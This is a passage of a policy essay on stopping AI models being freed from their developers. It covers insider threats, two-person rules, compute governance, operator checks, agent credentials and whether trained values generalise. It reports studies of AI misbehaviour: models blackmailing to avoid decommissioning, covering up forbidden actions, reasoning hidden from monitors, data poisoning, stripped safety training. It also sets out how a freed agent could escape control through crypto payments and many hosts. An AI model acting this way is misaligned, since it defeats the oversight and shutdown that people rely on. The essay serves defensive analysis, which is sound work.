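| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
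| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

An employee who wants to free a model belongs at level 3. RAND's recommended measures include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, letting fewer people reach them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. Laboratories could in principle reach level 3 now, since it is well short of level 5, which RAND thought nobody could yet reach.

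AI developers have adopted some access controls. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to model weights. It was also introducing limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which work because weights are large files. If a model takes up two terabytes and only one megabyte a second can leave unnoticed, a thief needs 23 days to copy it out. But that same month Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, the people in question here. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call for stricter access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes against insider threats, and write that developers still have not fully implemented RAND's framework.

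Studies of past insiders suggest that a laboratory that watches only for employees in debt will miss a good share of the danger. The British government's *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) examined more than 100 cases, ranging from fraud to leaks, in which people had abused their access at work. The main motive was money in 47% of them and ideology in 20%. Money seems to matter less in espionage alone. Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, found that 80% of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment and two-thirds had volunteered. Some of the unpaid spies may have hoped for money but been caught before they received any, and many felt loyal to another country, which is different from believing in a principle. Both studies also cover only people who were caught.

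### The physicist who feared a monopoly

Theodore Hall was 18 when he joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in January 1944. That October, on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence with the help of Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard. He then gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. He apparently took no money, and he said much later that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb.

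Los Alamos was about as closed as a research project can be, with censored mail, guards and fences. Spying in wartime could carry the death penalty, the heaviest punishment the government could threaten. Hall was never charged. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet telegrams, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and the government did not want to reveal in court how it knew. Klaus Fuchs, a more senior physicist and a convinced communist, was passing on many of the same secrets from the same laboratory, and neither man knew about the other.

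People still disagree about whether Hall made the world safer by ending the American monopoly or more dangerous by arming Stalin. He was certainly not greedy, and better pay would not have kept him loyal. Hall could carry the design of a bomb in his head and on a few sheets of paper, but nobody can memorize two terabytes of model weights. Someone who wants to free a model has to copy a very large file, which gives the laboratory a chance to step in.

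### Why a second person helps

Under a two-person rule, an authorized employee can copy the weights only if another authorized employee approves the request. The US armed forces have long used such rules for nuclear weapons. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges, copied a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency. The agency then said it would apply a two-person rule to its administrators.

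In the earlier example, 2,000 people had access to a model's weights and two of them would risk prison to free it. Either could act alone without the rule, but under the rule, if the company picks partners at random, each has a one in 1,999 chance of being paired with the other. Searching for the other is also dangerous, because nearly anyone the searcher approaches might report the conversation.

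Penalties and pay rises work only if the idealist fears punishment or would give up a principle for money. In the experiments on sacred values, offers of money made absolutists angrier. The two-person rule does not depend on what the idealist wants, because the second person usually has ordinary fears and loyalties. The company also doesn't have to question staff about machine consciousness, which would mostly penalize those who answer honestly.

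The two-person rule has weak points. Hall had a friend, Sax, who helped him, and people who share a conviction often work on the same team, so an employee who can choose the partner may choose a friend. A partner who approves 100 requests a day stops reading them. An administrator may be able to switch the rule off, unless that also takes two people. The rule works better if few people have access. If the company cut the 2,000 to 40 at random, there would be about a one in 25 chance that the group included anyone willing to risk prison.

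An insider might also change the model instead of stealing its weights. Banerjee and Aarne worry about models that someone has secretly trained to serve an attacker, and they cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. They do not think today's models are capable enough to scheme for an attacker over long periods. If later models are, an idealist could try to train one to seek its own release. A laboratory that worries about this should require a second person to approve changes to the training data as well as copies of the weights.

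### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the arguments told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through products for science or business. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

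An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It also said it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to allow for more security.

Keeping a model internal closes one of the three routes to ideological release, because outsiders can no longer rent the model under a false name or through a resold account. But customers of a closed model never had its weights, and employees who can reach the weights would still be able to after sales end. Ending sales may make the weights easier to guard, because a model that serves millions of customers has to run in many data centres, while one that serves a few thousand staff could run in fewer.

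Keeping a model internal could also give more employees a reason to free it. Hall acted because he thought one country should not have the bomb to itself, and an employee might feel the same about a company that has the most capable AI and will not share it. To a liberationist, a model that works in secret may look even more like a prisoner. A company that keeps its best models internal therefore needs stronger protection against its own staff than one that sells them, even though it has fewer outsiders to guard against.

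### Power in a few hands

Access control lets a small number of companies decide who may use a very powerful technology and for what, and outsiders have to trust their account of what it can do. That is a serious drawback even if the companies mean well. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it without fear that a supplier will change or withdraw it. AISI worries about the risks of open weights but lists these benefits, and adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. If only the company can examine the inside of its models, outsiders can't check whether it has missed something.

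Researchers can study a model closely without taking a copy away. A company can let them examine the weights on its own machines, under the same two-person rule as its staff, and the outside evaluators Amodei proposed would work in much the same way. The company could also publish the weights of its older models once open models had matched them. This would give researchers more to study, while giving people who want to free AI little that they could not already download. Publishing weights does not spread power evenly, however, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies.

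This deals with the complaint about research better than the complaint about power. If the company chooses its own evaluators, it can choose friendly ones, and a customer it turns away has nowhere to appeal. An independent body with the legal right to decide who gets access would help, though it would not reassure people who distrust governments. The critics are right that securing the weights does not justify leaving every decision about a model to its owner. A laboratory can keep the weights secure and still let outsiders inspect the model. Giving people outside the company some say in how the model is used might also remove part of the grievance that motivated Hall.

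### What it does to competitors

Access control does little to stop laboratories from giving AI control under competitive pressure, because the laboratories own the models. A two-person rule prevents an employee from copying the weights, but neither that rule nor a decision to keep the model internal prevents managers from putting the model in charge of the company's research.

Companies that rent their models from a supplier are slightly easier to influence. The supplier could require the trading firm from the first example to keep a dealer who approves large orders. But the firm could switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on its limits, or download an open model that is a few months behind the best closed ones.

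Good security may still slow the race indirectly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Open-weight models are only four months behind, so that lead is already small, and a rival that steals the leader's weights eliminates it immediately. A laboratory that keeps its weights safe has more time to be careful, although nothing obliges it to use the time that way.

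## What can control of computing power do against each route?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, but the copies do nothing until somebody runs them on chips. In 2009, well before the present AI boom, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas suggested controlling AI through its hardware by outlawing the production of more powerful computers. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he later gave up the idea and no longer thought anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

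Modern proposals are much narrower. In the most thorough early case for compute governance, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would leave ordinary computers alone and control only the specialized chips in AI data centres. By their estimate, these made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. They give four reasons why such chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models:

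- Large groups of them are easy to detect, because thousands of chips in one place use a great deal of power.
- A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, whereas software leaks and spreads.
- Inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing they can do.
- Very few firms make them. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

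Outsiders can already partly measure how AI computing power is distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Training a model and running one

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Newer runs are probably larger, because the computing power used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year, but developers rarely publish the figures.

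An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each reaches 30% of its top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume. One chip then does about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour. The whole run takes 468 million chip-hours, or about 217,000 chips working for 90 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $940 million. Companies that own their chips pay less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

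Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a Chinese open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run. Someone who didn't want to depend on a company to serve the model could rent a server with eight H100s, which is enough to run many large open-weight models.

| | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
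| Train a model like Grok 4 | 217,000 for 90 days | 468 million | $940 million |
| Run one agent for a day on a rented server | 8 | 192 | $384 |
| Run one agent for a day through a cheap service | A share of someone else's | Unknown | $24 |

The training run uses about 2.4 million times as many chip-hours as a day on the rented server. Compute governance can therefore stop an idealist from building a frontier model. De Garis's Cosmists, for example, could not buy 217,000 chips unnoticed. But it can hardly stop anyone from running a model they already have. Altering a model is also cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

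Chips limit how large a release can become. Running a hundred thousand agents at $24 a day each would cost $2.4 million a day, and somebody would have to supply the machines.

### Who has to show identification to rent chips?

Banks must check who their customers are, and a government could require the same of cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. Sastry and colleagues favour such checks only for customers who buy computing on an industrial scale. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule of this kind for foreign customers. The department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the order.

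Recent American rules control access to computing power by restricting chip exports. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chips to go to China only if the recipient screens out unauthorized remote users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each.

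Data centres now have a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, but no such reason to ask about someone who rents eight chips. Even if each copy of a freed agent had eight chips to itself, it would take 95 copies to reach the threshold, and the rule would still apply only if the customer was a company from one of the listed countries.

An agent has no identity documents, so it needs suppliers that accept payment without them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* names services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, and reports that a growing number of cloud services sell computing power the same way. Some markets for spare computing power require only a cryptocurrency wallet. Agents can also use hosts in several countries, so the paper concludes that central control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they exist.

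A more basic weakness of identity checks against a committed idealist is that they reveal who a customer is but not what the customer plans to do. Ayrey, who runs Truth Terminal under his own name, would pass any of them. Checks make punishment easier, which deters people who fear it but not someone willing to go to prison.

### Checking a rival's promises

Competitors need proof that their rivals are holding back too, and chips give them something to count.

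Suppose the leading laboratories agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Breaking the agreement would take at least 94 million chip-hours, or about 43,000 H100s for 90 days. That is hard to hide from someone who knows where all the chips are, but the record of chips has to be nearly complete. A company that owned a million H100s and hid one in 20 of them could finish the forbidden run on the hidden chips in about 78 days.

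By late 2026, governments and companies had put some of the necessary checks in place.

| Check | What it could show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training very large models | Law in the European Union; an American order lapsed in 2025 |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip has left the country where it belongs | Nvidia has deployed software; a bill is before Congress |
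| Inspection of data centres | How many chips a site holds | Nvidia has inspected some customers; no AI treaty provides for it |
| Monitoring of what chips are doing | Whether they are training a model | A research proposal |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. Without such reports, outsiders have to estimate how many operations a developer used. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models above that level, had to infer the number for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its test scores. The reports go to a regulator, so they reassure rivals only if the rivals trust the regulator.

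A location check can work by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a unique secret key so that no other chip can reply in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request is sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the owner would have to account for any chip that stopped replying.

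The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the method could be inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

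Congress may soon pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also allows "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first, a problem that random visits would fix.

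The American measures are designed to keep chips away from China rather than to reassure it. China has reason to distrust an American chip that reports its location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. The same technology could support a treaty, but both sides would need to be able to examine it, and China would expect similar access to American data centres.

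### What a count of chips cannot show

Counting chips works best for checking a promise about training. It provides little evidence of whether a human still approves an AI's decisions. The trading firm in the first example uses about the same number of chips whether or not a dealer checks its large orders. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with autonomous weapons.

Amodei's proposed waiting period falls in between, because a laboratory could run a new model for customers and for its own researchers on the same machines. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An outsider can see spending on that scale, but needs logs or an evaluator inside the company to learn how much of it goes to AI doing research.

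Compute governance is well suited to restraining a race between laboratories to train stronger models, but it can do much less to stop firms and armies from competing by dismissing the people who review their AI's decisions.

### Smuggled chips

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced AI chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

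The hearing did not establish how many chips reached China, which McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the most important question. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest about $3 billion worth went through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. If they were all H100s in one data centre, they could do about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly half the computation used to train Grok 4. The chips may well have gone to many different buyers, but an agreement that limited training to 10^26 operations would need to keep track of that many chips.

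Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, show how weak a private inspection can be. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visiting its data centres, because the company seemed not to want the visitors to look at some of the boxes. McGuire writes that Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and investigators have not settled the matter. A supplier in this position can only stop selling, but a treaty could give inspectors the right to open the boxes.

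Buyers can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. At the hearing, the committee's chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule addresses this practice and also requires licences for chips going to those three countries as well as Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

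None of this matters much to an idealist, who can rent eight chips legally.

### Fewer chips, in more places

Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. The newest estimate, from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an agent that costs $24 a day now would cost about $1.85 a day in a year and 14 cents a day in two years.

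Roodman's figure is for the price of using models, which also reflects cheaper chips and competition between suppliers. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability seems to fall more slowly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, or fell to roughly a third each year. If that continued for three years, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take about 8,000 H100s for 90 days and cost around $35 million. Many companies could afford that, though almost no individuals could.

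Efficiency gains weaken control of computing power less against competing laboratories than against people who want to free an AI. Laboratories in a race want the best model, and Sastry and colleagues expect that to keep requiring more computing power, even as any fixed level of ability requires less. Inspectors could therefore keep watching a small number of very large data centres. Someone who wants to free an AI needs only a good enough model, and efficiency gains steadily let more people run one, and eventually train one.

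A developer could also split a training run between sites to avoid notice. If a site attracts attention once it has 760 H100s, a run that needs 217,000 would have to use at least 286 sites to keep each one below that level. The sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data during training, though newer training methods reduce this. Epoch AI suggests that developers may spread training over more clusters of chips anyway, as they run into limits on how long a single run can usefully last. The November rule covers this tactic by counting linked data centres as one, so inspectors would have to find the links as well as the buildings.

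### Surveillance and state power

Governments that can see and withhold computing power gain control over something the economy increasingly depends on. Sastry and colleagues favour compute governance but warn that it could expose private information and trade secrets, help powerful companies bend the rules to their advantage, and make it easier to suppress dissent. A remote switch that disables chips would also be a target for hackers. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, which would at least prevent one government or company from deciding alone.

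Controls also tend to reach further than their designers say. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) complained that it applied to a "vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer goods. The SIA's members had an interest in objecting because they sell chips, but governments in allied countries protested too. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026.

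In July, China objected for its own reasons to the chip measures in the American defence bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A country that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong incentive to make its own. If China succeeded, the United States would lose both the power to withhold chips and an easy way to count them.

Sastry and colleagues would protect privacy mainly by exempting small-scale computing. This is sensible for agreements between laboratories that use hundreds of thousands of chips, which can be verified without watching a student's laptop. But the exemption also covers almost all the computing an idealist needs. To catch a person running one agent on a gaming computer, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers and what people do on them, which comes close to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

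## What can technical containment do when the operator wants it, and when the operator does not?

Technical containment works only if somebody sets it up and leaves it in place. Usually that is the operator, the person or company that runs the AI and holds its passwords. The trading firm that let its AI trade alone would be a willing operator, because it would like to limit the AI if it could do so without losing more clients. The programmer who wants to free a captive model is an unwilling operator, who will remove any limit an operator can. Other people then have to contain the AI. The developer can act before the model gets out, and the companies that supply it with machines, payments and customers can act afterwards.

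### Checks a firm can afford

A willing operator can start by limiting the AI's permissions. The trading firm could give its AI an account that accepts orders up to $100,000 and rejects anything larger. The limit belongs in the order system, behind a password the AI doesn't have, so it holds even if the AI ignores an instruction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports such cases, in which Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The firm could also cut the AI off from the internet, but then the AI couldn't do most of the work that firms want from agents.

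Permissions cost little and don't delay work that stays within them. Human review is expensive. If a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the firm needs more than 100 full-time reviewers. But in Anthropic's sample of agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if the firm reviewed only irreversible actions, it would have 80 a day, which one person could review in under seven hours. The other 9,920 would go ahead at once, and the firm could undo mistakes later. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. A hospital would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions than the software companies that dominate Anthropic's sample, and many small reversible mistakes can add up to an irreversible loss.

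Competing firms can keep a check in place without any law if it removes what they would gain by handing their decisions over to AI, either because the check costs little or because it prevents losses. If the check removes only part of that gain, a penalty can remove the remainder, and it can be smaller than the penalty needed without the check.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

Firms also run agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28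 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. So the agents had to choose between safety and cost, as a firm under competitive pressure does.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 or less. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

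Agents in the sepsis teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. On the news task the link was much weaker.

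In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements and named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points. A safety lead without the document raised it by 26 points but made almost no difference on the news task. Some obvious remedies, such as having the agents review one another's work or share a group chat, did not reliably help.

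A firm can name a lead without adding an agent, since the lead is one of the eight programmers. Acting on the lead's advice still costs money, because catching more sepsis cases means treating more patients. The lead is also an AI, so naming one does not keep a human in control. It does make human checks easier, because a supervisor can read one document and question one agent instead of nine.

Supervising a model by reading what it writes is also becoming less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors need not be expensive. In *Returning to the Neuron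 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons in open-weight models, without extra training, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than purpose-built detectors. A firm that rents a closed model cannot inspect the model's internal activity and has to rely on the supplier to do so.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

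An operator who has a model's weights and does not want containment can ignore every check described so far, but will find it harder to add what the developer left out of the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build models that had never learned any biology useful for making a weapon. They used related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Their filter has two steps. First, a program searches each training document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. Over 91% of documents pass this step. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then reads the rest and rejects those on dangerous topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded every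 document the word list caught, about 8% of the main training data.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the dangerous subject. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the subject, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering remained effective, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

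Those earlier safeguards mostly come from further training of a finished model, which may leave dangerous knowledge in place. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget, appeared to hide such knowledge rather than remove it. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, from June 2026, describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that can be switched off. A developer publishing such a model might be able to leave those parts out.

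A filtered model can still use dangerous facts if someone supplies them. The models in the experiment were also small and weak by current standards. Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies such as using abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency without precise knowledge.

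Filtering may work better against idealists than against terrorists, because someone who frees an AI because it might be suffering has little reason to teach it about viruses. But filtering reduces only the harm a freed AI could do, not its chance of staying free. An agent that supports itself by writing product descriptions needs to know how to program, keep accounts and deal with customers. A developer can't filter out those skills, because customers pay for them.

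### Could a model refuse to work unsupervised?

A developer could also train a model to stop working when nobody is in charge. For example, the model might require an accountable person to renew its permission every week. It would need a reliable way to recognize that person, and it would have to tell whether it had been freed or a firm had just left it running over a holiday.

Refusing to work is a tendency rather than knowledge, so filtering is unlikely to protect it, and whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. Retraining might even remove the refusal by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on ordinary encyclopedia text, one of the best existing safeguards quickly stopped working, even though the text was unrelated to the subject it guarded. Training a model to refuse is more useful if the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can then back up the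 refusal by closing the account, which, as Hu and colleagues point out, halts the agent instantly.

Such a model would still put a liberationist in an awkward position. If it consistently asks for human supervision, anyone who frees it must either ignore that request or retrain it to ask for something else, which is hard to reconcile with respecting its freedom. The liberationist could reply that the developer instilled the wish for supervision, much as Bales objects to making AIs that want to serve. That reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to any wish for freedom that appears after retraining.

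### Cutting off machines, money and customers

A freed AI still needs somewhere to run, a way to pay and customers. A host can switch off its own machines even if sealed hardware prevents it from seeing what they are doing. But the AI needs only one willing host, and there are many to choose from.

Payments involve fewer intermediaries. A freed agent would probably rely on cryptocurrency, and nobody can disable its wallet. However, the companies that issue the dollar-linked tokens USDC and USDT can freeze those tokens in a particular wallet, and have done so. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it.

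The online marketplaces where an agent finds work may be the best place to stop it. An agent can run almost anywhere, but it has to sell where the customers are, and most of them use a few large marketplaces. Even a short suspension could bankrupt an agent with little money saved.

Cutting off a committed group's hosting and funding can weaken it without destroying it. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations. Volunteers soon copied the site to more than a thousand other servers, but the money was harder to replace. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that it had lost 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing for a time to raise funds. It survived because it had supporters, and a popular AI agent might have them too.

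No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything when these companies acted. People who distrust concentrated power can fairly ask who else might lose their bank account or website in the same way. Honest mistakes would also be common. A host might have 10,000 agents, ten of which have nobody in charge. A detector that caught nine of those ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 109 agents, of which about 100 would be lawful. The host could avoid cutting off lawful customers by first allowing two days for someone to take responsibility for each flagged agent.

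### Identity papers for agents

Agents would be easier to sort if each carried proof that someone is responsible for it. A person or company could register an agent with an issuer, which would check who they are and give the agent a digitally signed credential. A marketplace would verify the signature before letting the agent sell anything. If the agent misbehaved or its owner stopped answering messages, the issuer would cancel the credential, and every marketplace that checked it would turn the agent away.

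Identity checks on people who rent chips do little against an idealist like Ayrey, who would happily give his name. A credential for the agent does more. It works as deterrence by denial, because the issuer can cancel it whether or not the idealist fears punishment.

Existing schemes provide only part of this. Hu and colleagues describe a protocol that uses cryptographic identifiers to help agents find one another and work together securely. An identifier can show that an agent is the same one as before, but not who is responsible for it. Remote attestation might help with that. Nous Research used it to prove that no human controlled a bot's accounts, but an agent's owner could also use it to prove that the agent runs a program with a working stop control.

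The scheme would need wide adoption, though not necessarily a law. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began marking every website without an encrypted connection as "not secure", which gave those sites a strong reason to get the certificate that encryption requires. Large marketplaces could put similar pressure on agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also mentions payment systems designed for machines, such as Google's AP2. These systems are new enough that their designers could still require a credential for payment.

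But websites would have to tell agents from people, and the simplest way is to make everyone prove who they are. That would harm dissidents and others who need to stay anonymous. A single issuer of credentials would also have the sole power to switch agents off, which is what decentralists object to. Several independent issuers would reduce that danger, but if one were careless, marketplaces would have to stop accepting its credentials.

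### When an agent is already at large

If an agent has copies on several hosts, shutting down one copy at a time gives the others time to make more. Hosts should therefore shut down the copies together, which they can do quickly only if they have agreed beforehand who decides and whom to call.

Police have dealt with something similar. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. That April they used the servers to remove Emotet from infected machines. By November criminals had rebuilt the network. So a joint operation can be very effective without being final, especially if the people responsible remain free to start again.

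A plan for an agent at large should also cover what happens to the agent afterwards. Investigators would want a copy to study. Promising to store the agent rather than erase it might also make liberationists less determined to resist, and would require few resources.

### Will the AI's own values hold?

If nobody can stop a freed AI, its behavior depends on its values, which depend mostly on how its developer trained it. The developer cannot train it for every situation it will meet, so those values have to carry over to situations that training did not cover.

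*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas that tempt an AI to do wrong. In one, the AI could avoid being decommissioned by blackmailing an employee who is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 very similar stories in which the AI resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on stories in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

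Training on much less material of a very different kind produced the same result. This material consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who trains on near-copies may therefore end up with a model that passes the test but is hardly any safer.

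In another experiment, training on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training also survived later rounds of training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents working as researchers found ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and it would be much harder to test how an AI behaves over a year without supervision.

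Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this, because they chose to describe methods that generalized unusually well. They also found that in one test the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Its good behaviour seems to depend partly on the character it is playing, and a freed AI may not keep playing that character for long. On Spore.fun, two agents with identical code were publishing opposite views within two weeks.

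Good behaviour in training can also hide differences in values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models still adopted different values in new situations. An idealist who judges a model's character from a few months of pleasant conversation could easily be wrong.

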